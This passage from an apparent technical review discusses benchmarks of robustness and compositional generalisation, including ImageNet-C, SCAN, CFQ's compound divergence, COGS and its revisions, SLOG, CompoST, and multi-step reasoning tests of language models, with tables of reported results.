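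A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a failure rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and adjusting for size reduced the difference to about 0.5 points. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 12.5 points. The largest version of DINOv2, trained without captions on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3 per cent. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close to that rate.

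DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training method, so comparing CLIP models of the same size is a fairer test of curation. The table gives ImageNet-C failure rates for four such models.

| Training data | Images (millions) | Severity 1 (%) | Severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller version | 400 | 10.4 | 51.6 |
| MetaCLIP, larger version | 2,500 | 8.5 | 45.5 |
| DFN-2B, filtered for quality | 2,000 | 6.7 | 41.6 |
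| LAION and COYO combined, used for EVA-02 | 2,000 | 5.4 | 29.6 |

The two MetaCLIP models used the same method of selecting data, and the one trained on more data did better. The filtered dataset gave better results with fewer images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute EVA-02's low failure rate to its combination of data sources, but EVA-02 networks are also trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which may have helped.

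Filtering the training data may also have made one model less robust. When the researchers laid a pattern of circles over photographs at about 55 per cent opacity, DFN-2B had the highest failure rate of the four models, 87.7 per cent. They suggest that the quality filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects. A developer who removes poor images from a training set could similarly lose the blurred and badly lit ones that would have prepared the model for images from a poor camera.

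Zimmerli and colleagues also state that ImageNet-C's noise, blur and weather corruptions are typically absent from standard training data, whereas Li and colleagues easily found examples in LAION. Both could be partly right if such images are present but rare. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger datasets reduced failures much more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C, which would make sense if the web has plenty of paintings but few photographs with heavy Gaussian noise. Neither study counted corrupted images. A corruption filter like the one behind LAION-Natural could count them, and retraining CLIP without the images it found would show how much CLIP's ImageNet-C score depends on them.

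## Whether SCAN results carry over to other tests and to natural language

A method can raise a SCAN score without helping on the sentences people use, just as it can raise an ImageNet-C score without helping on new photographs. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) doubted that progress on SCAN would extend to natural language, because SCAN's commands cover so little of English grammar. Later tests still require models to combine familiar parts in new ways, but use sentences closer to English.

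### Database questions and compound divergence

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, a collection of 239,357 English questions, each paired with a query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a large database of facts. The model has to translate the question into the query. A typical question is "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a person's name. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN when counted the same way.

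Lake and Baroni chose by hand what to leave out of SCAN's training sets. Keysers and colleagues instead calculated how much a split tests new combinations. They call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. If a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" have the same atoms but new compounds. Keysers and colleagues consider a split good if it keeps each atom equally common in training and test but makes the compounds as different as possible.

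Let pₖ be the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. Then

divergence = 1 − Σ pₖᵃ · qₖ¹⁻ᵃ

The exponent a is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. A divergence of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

For example, suppose there are two items, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test. If they are atoms, the divergence is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.40. If they are compounds, it is 1 − (0.125 + 0.722), or about 0.15. The smaller exponent for compounds makes their exact frequencies matter less than whether they occur in training. If training contained only the first compound and the test contained both equally often, the compound divergence would be 0.46, close to the unseen compound's 0.5 share of the test.

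Keysers and colleagues then searched both CFQ and SCAN for splits with the highest compound divergence they could reach, about 0.7, while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, high divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, high divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
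| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The networks had about 96,000 training questions on CFQ, so a shortage of examples does not obviously explain their mistakes. Across CFQ splits with different divergences, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11 to 22 per cent. Length still mattered, since a split by query length gave lower accuracy than its compound divergence would predict. The networks' most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female".

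### Sentences and logical forms

COGS asks a model to translate English sentences into logical forms, which state who did what to whom. For "A girl painted the box", the answer is

*box(x_4); girl(x_1) AND paint.agent(x_2, x_1) AND paint.theme(x_2, x_4)

This describes a painting event, x_2, in which the girl, x_1, paints the box, x_4. The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the".

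The test covers 21 kinds of generalisation, with 1,000 sentences for each. Eighteen are lexical. In one, "hedgehog" is always the subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three are structural. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". In the remaining two, clauses or prepositional phrases are nested more deeply than in any training sentence.

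Kim and Linzen's networks got 96 to 99 per cent of ordinary test sentences right. On the new combinations, a transformer averaged 35 per cent, and two kinds of LSTM averaged 32 and 16 per cent. Accuracy was at or near zero on all three structural cases. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Showing the networks each held-out word in 100 training examples instead of one helped considerably, but only on lexical cases.

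Better training later raised a transformer's overall accuracy on COGS to 81 per cent, but the model still solved none of the structural cases. A model can score as high as 85.7 per cent while getting every structural case wrong, if it gets every lexical case right.

### Whether methods and rankings transfer

Methods for learning words on SCAN seem to help mainly with word learning on other tests. The next table uses COGS results that Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) collected in *ReCOGS*. T5 and BART are transformers pretrained on large amounts of text.

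| Method | Lexical cases (%) | Phrase as subject (%) | Deeper clauses (%) | Deeper prepositional phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with better training | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network with a built-in lexicon | 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta-learning | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BART | 91 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| T5 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Lake and Baroni used a different meta-learning method in 2023, and it also handled new words but failed on longer commands.

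*-CFQ* (2020) notes that accuracy on CFQ falls as compound divergence rises, even for architectures designed for compositional generalisation, including CGPS, which had improved SCAN scores. Furrer and colleagues found in 2020 that even models such as BERT, an early pretrained transformer, did poorly on this type of question, as Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) recount in *CompoST*.

On the high-divergence splits, the LSTM was the best of the three networks on SCAN and the worst on CFQ, in both cases by more than the statistical uncertainty. Moisio and colleagues cite a wider 2023 comparison by Sun and colleagues, which found that benchmarks for compositional generalisation rank models differently, and take this as a sign that at least some of the benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to. The benchmarks could also be measuring distinct abilities, in which case no single ranking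 would exist. Either way, a developer cannot use a SCAN ranking to choose a model for database questions.

### How the answer format affects COGS

Wu and colleagues suspected that some failures on COGS had little to do with meaning. COGS requires the exact logical form, including the variable numbers, even though renaming a variable consistently does not change the meaning.

They first removed symbols that carry no information. COGS writes the variable x_3 as three separate symbols, so "x" follows a comma 44,846 times in the training data, while the most common name, "Emma", does so 4,279 times. This could bias a network towards "x" even where a name belongs. Removing the "x" and underscore raised a transformer's accuracy from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent on sentences that use a name as an object when the training data had used it only as a subject.

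The variable numbers cause a different problem in long sentences. If the highest number in training is 47, the network's internal representation of 48 stays random. Wu and colleagues joined short training examples into longer ones, which introduced higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose well above the best published results.

However, unfamiliar numbers were probably not the main reason for the original failures. Kim and Linzen had found that the numbers were the only mistake in just 0.5 per cent of wrong answers on deeper nesting, while the network stopped too early in 90.3 per cent. Joining examples also trains a network on long answers, which more likely explains most of the gain.

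Phrases such as "the cake on the table" were harder. Wu and colleagues moved some grammatical objects to the front of the sentence and inserted filler words such as "um", so that these phrases appeared at a wider range of positions. A transformer's accuracy when these phrases were subjects rose from 0 to 20.5 per cent.

Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, includes these changes but replaces the position numbers with random ones. It accepts any logical form that matches the correct one after consistent renaming and reordering. The test became easier in some ways but harder overall, because the numbers no longer help a network track word order. On prepositional phrases as subjects, an LSTM got 13.4 per cent right and a transformer 4.5 per cent.

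Changing the format can also change the task. One alternative version of COGS removes variables, and models do much better on it. But in that version, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes, in effect, "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which could also mean that one zebra needs a different one to walk. Part of the improvement comes from models no longer having to track whether both mentions refer to the same zebra.

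### More structural cases

COGS has only three structural cases, so it reveals little about which structures are difficult. Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) extended it to 17 cases in *SLOG*, with 1,000 test sentences each, as in COGS. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) divides these into six on nesting depth, four on where modifiers appear, one on relative clauses and six on questions. It also states that SLOG's training data contain no relative clauses or questions, but Moisio and colleagues, who generated their own versions of the dataset, give training examples of both. Many of the test cases therefore put a familiar structure in a new role. For example, a model trained on "What did Emma eat?" has to interpret "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?".

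Answer format affects SLOG too. On questions like the one about the jacket, transformers often marked two roles as unknown, as if the question asked both what the boy returned and to whom. This happened in 63.2 per cent of answers when the parts of the logical form followed the sentence's word order. When Moisio and colleagues changed only the order of those parts, putting the jacket before the act of returning it, the figure fell to 18.1 per cent.

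Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from the structural failures. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes lexical generalisation as "smart template filling" and structural generalisation as a more thorough test of human-like language use. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) concludes that handling structural cases requires systems designed around sentence structure.

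Training can supply some of that knowledge. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) gave T5 extra pretraining in rearranging sentences according to their grammar. Two versions of this method raised T5's accuracy on deep centre embedding by 8 and 14 percentage points. Centre embedding places one clause in the middle of another, as in "the mouse that the cat chased escaped".

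### Whether structural tests are fair

A structural test is informative only if the training data give a learner some reason to choose the intended answer. In 2019, before COGS existed, Geiger and colleagues proposed a strict standard for such training data. As Moisio and colleagues describe it, a training set is fair if it includes every operation applied to every kind of input that operation takes in the test. A simple program that memorised these pairs could then work out all the answers.

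By this standard, the hedgehog test is fair, because "the hedgehog" has the same logical form as "the baby", and the training data contain many phrases of that form as objects. "The cake on the table" has a more complicated form, which never appears as a subject in the training data, so testing it as a subject is unfair. By the same reasoning, all three structural cases in COGS are unfair.

Wu and colleagues tentatively accepted that the test with prepositional phrases might be unfair. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner who has seen such phrases only as objects could reasonably conclude that they do not occur as subjects. They still thought it worth asking whether a model would learn the more general rule.

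Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that the task is not well posed. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar's group found that lexical cases become harder when the held-out word behaves less like other words of its class, and that structural cases become easier after training on some examples of the missing structure. They also found that pretrained language models, whose training data already included the structure, handle these cases without difficulty. This last finding is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' table, where neither T5 nor BART got any of these sentences right. Pretraining on a structure in English is evidently not always enough for a model to translate it into COGS's notation.

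Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the structural cases are harder than the lexical ones. They also argue that people understand new structures all the time. Their example is a sentence whose subject begins "The fact that the hedgehog ate almost the whole cake" and continues for another 22 words before the main verb. Readers can understand the sentence even though few will have met a subject with exactly that structure. But they have met many other complicated subjects, so their success does not show that someone who knew only COGS's training sentences could do the same.

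The better evidence that SCAN results carry over comes from changing the training data. Moisio and colleagues had found on SCAN that adding more kinds of structure to the training data helped a transformer generalise to another kind, and they tested whether the same was true on COGS. Prepositional phrases appeared only in objects in all the training data, and the test sentences had them in subjects. The transformer at first got 1.7 per cent of the test sentences right. Accuracy rose to 55.4 per cent when they added other ways of building noun phrases, such as "a dog eating a bone", "a big dog" and "a mouse that walked", in both subjects and objects. It reached 73.3 per cent when they also added plurals and more verb tenses. Enlarging the original dataset by 60 per cent with more sentences of the same kinds made no difference.

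Two artificial structures, such as "the dog a2 a deck", then raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent. This last gain is weaker evidence because the artificial structures look much like prepositional phrases, with an invented word in place of "on".

A related experiment helps to separate the effect of variety from that of position numbers. Wu and colleagues had raised accuracy to 24.7 per cent by adding phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects, and credited the wider range of position numbers. If the range were the reason, adding the phrases to subjects alone should have worked as well, since the test puts the unfamiliar phrases in subjects. Moisio and colleagues got 32.0 per cent when the phrases appeared in both places and 0.2 per cent when they appeared only in subjects. The network apparently needed examples showing that different noun phrases can appear in the same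 places.

The critics are right that the original training data give a learner little reason to expect prepositional phrases in subjects. But a transformer can generalise to the missing combination without seeing it, once enough other noun phrases appear as both subjects and objects. That training set would still be unfair under the strict standard, which therefore rules out a test that an ordinary network can largely pass. On 13 of SLOG's cases, however, Moisio and colleagues' changes to the data and format raised average accuracy only from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent.

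### When greater divergence helps

These results also give reason to doubt that compound divergence is a general measure of difficulty. Adding new words and structures to the training set makes it less like the test set, so both atom and compound divergence increase. Keysers and colleagues' findings would lead us to expect lower accuracy, but in Moisio and colleagues' SCAN experiments accuracy rose, with correlations between compound divergence and accuracy of 0.89 to 0.96.

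Compound divergence can rise even when every test compound remains in the training set. Suppose two compounds each make up half of both the training set and the test set, so the divergence is 0. Adding other compounds to the training set until the original two make up only 5 per cent of it each raises the divergence to about 0.21, although the new examples may help a learner find the general rule.

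Keysers and colleagues increased compound divergence by moving examples between training and test, which left more test combinations unseen. Moisio and colleagues kept the test the same and broadened the training data. Compound divergence may therefore work well for comparing splits of one dataset, but it poorly predicts whether adding varied data will help.

### Pretraining and held-out words

COGS and SCAN both depend on controlling where a word appears in training, and pretraining removes this control. Web text used for pretraining probably contains thousands of sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, and even more with "jump" in every kind of phrase, so these uses are not new to the model even if the fine-tuning data leaves them out. The model may still have to learn COGS's notation, but it has already learned what kind of word "hedgehog" is.

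For this reason, Wu and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, citing Kim and colleagues (2022). The published COGS scores cannot show how much pretraining helps, because T5's 97 per cent on lexical cases is only slightly higher than the 95 per cent of a transformer without pretraining. T5 could have reached its score by generalising to "hedgehog" or by having seen the word in pretraining.

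Invented words, such as "daxy" in Lake and Baroni's experiment, partly solve this problem. A model cannot have learned from pretraining how "daxy" behaves if the word did not exist. But a completely new word has an untrained representation, like the variable number 48 in COGS, so a failure could mean that the model cannot generalise or only that it has not learned to process the new symbol. Giving the model several ordinary examples of the invented word in one position, and testing it in another, would help distinguish these explanations.

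An experimenter can invent a noun that is absent from a model's pretraining data, but cannot easily invent a new grammatical structure to replace relative clauses. Schmidt and colleagues point out that even when the pretraining data are public, it is hardly possible to check them for more than exact matches.

### Where English does not follow the rules

A model that always generalised in the way SCAN and COGS reward would make mistakes in English. Kim and Linzen give the example of verbs of giving. English allows both "Jane shipped the cake to John" and "Jane shipped John the cake", but while it allows "Emma donated the book to the museum", most speakers reject "Emma donated the museum the book". COGS includes only verbs that allow both patterns, so it tests whether a model can extend a rule but not whether it can learn the rule's exceptions.

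Natural language also has idioms, irregular verbs and words with several meanings. Moisio and colleagues note that when a model fails on ordinary text, it can be hard to tell whether it has missed the rule or the exception. Artificial languages avoid this problem by leaving out the exceptions. Some sentences in COGS are still ambiguous, so it uses fixed rules to assign each a single reading. In "Emma saw a cat in a house beside a table", either the cat or the house could be beside the table, but COGS always attaches "beside a table" to the nearest noun, "house".

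A good translation model must both follow rules and depart from them. In French, "run a marathon" is "courir un marathon", but "run a company" is "diriger une entreprise". A model that always translated "run" the same way, as SCAN requires, would get at least one of these phrases wrong.

Simple consistency tests can therefore penalise correct translations. "My brother is tired" is "Mon frère est fatigué" in French, and "My sister is tired" is "Ma sœur est fatiguée", so changing one English word changes three French words. A test that allowed only the word for "brother" to change would count this as an error, although the translation is correct. The "daxy" test avoided this problem, because "daxiste" never had to change, but it also left out much of what makes translation difficult.

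### Large language models

In an early test for the same weakness in large language models, Dziri and colleagues (2023) gave models that are now several generations old multiplication problems and logic puzzles. Schmidt and colleagues summarise the study as finding that even the advanced models of that time failed systematically when a problem needed longer chains of reasoning than those in training.

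Schmidt and colleagues' own benchmark, CompoST, also uses database questions, drawn from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. Its main advantage is that the researchers know exactly which simpler questions make up each harder one. For example, a model might learn from "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?". It then has to answer a question that combines parts of both, about a person who is married to Robinson's child and is a parent of Malia Obama.

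In the easy, medium and hard versions, the training examples can cover up to 75, 50 and 25 per cent of each full question's relations respectively, with a minimum of two relations. Schmidt and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 (70B), Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder (7B), OLMo 2 (7B) and GPT-4o-mini. They ran each query and compared the results with the correct ones using the F1 score, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that are returned, and has a maximum of 1.

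| Best model for each method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Prompt with examples | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Relevant simpler questions in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Relevant simpler questions in the prompt, with fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The low scores from prompting alone are weak evidence of how well a model combines parts, because the model also needs to know DBpedia's names for relations. On the hard version, the score was only 0.51 even for questions with a single relation when the prompt contained examples.

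The fine-tuned results are better evidence. On the hard version, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.95 on its training questions, which have at most two relations, so it had learned the parts well. If it got each relation right 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would answer about 63 per cent of nine-relation questions correctly. It scored 0.01 on the largest questions, which have about nine relations. Mistakes on individual relations cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. Part of the difficulty may be writing a much longer query than any in training, as it is on SCAN's length split, where a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached only 23 per cent.

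Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *ClassicLogic*, apply the same principle to puzzles such as Sudoku. Their benchmark lists the strategies needed to solve each puzzle and breaks advanced strategies into simpler ones. Researchers can then check whether a model that fails an advanced puzzle has mastered the simpler strategies.

Other recent tests vary the number of steps and keep the kind of step the same. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, gave five models problems with 5 to 50 steps. One task involved moving objects on a grid, another updating seven variables, and a third keeping track of alliances and rivalries among ten agents. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of getting all N steps right is

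P(correct) = pᴺ

The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over all lengths, with 40 problems for each length and task.

| Model | Grid (%) | Variables (%) | Alliances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 71.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.0 | 30.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 19.8 | 31.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 1.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the variables task, the estimated p was 0.987. The formula then predicts 52 per cent accuracy at 50 steps, close to the 55 per cent that Chapra and colleagues measured. A model can therefore often fail at long tasks even if it rarely gets an individual step wrong.

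The formula works less well for alliances. Claude's estimated p of 0.863 predicts 23 per cent accuracy at 10 steps, but measured accuracy was 5 per cent. One wrong alliance can change many others, so errors are not independent. Chapra and colleagues also found that 14.5 per cent of all correct answers followed at least one wrong intermediate step, so judging a model by its final answers alone can make it look more reliable than it is.

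Depth tests resemble SCAN's length split more than its "jump" split, because they require more steps rather than a new combination. They also omit the systems most relevant to judging AI in late 2026. Chapra and colleagues tested no models trained for long reasoning and gave none of the models tools, although a short program could track all seven variables without error. The models in CompoST are small or old. The results show that several language models from 2024 and early 2025 had trouble combining steps they could often carry out separately, but these results do not establish a limit for current models.
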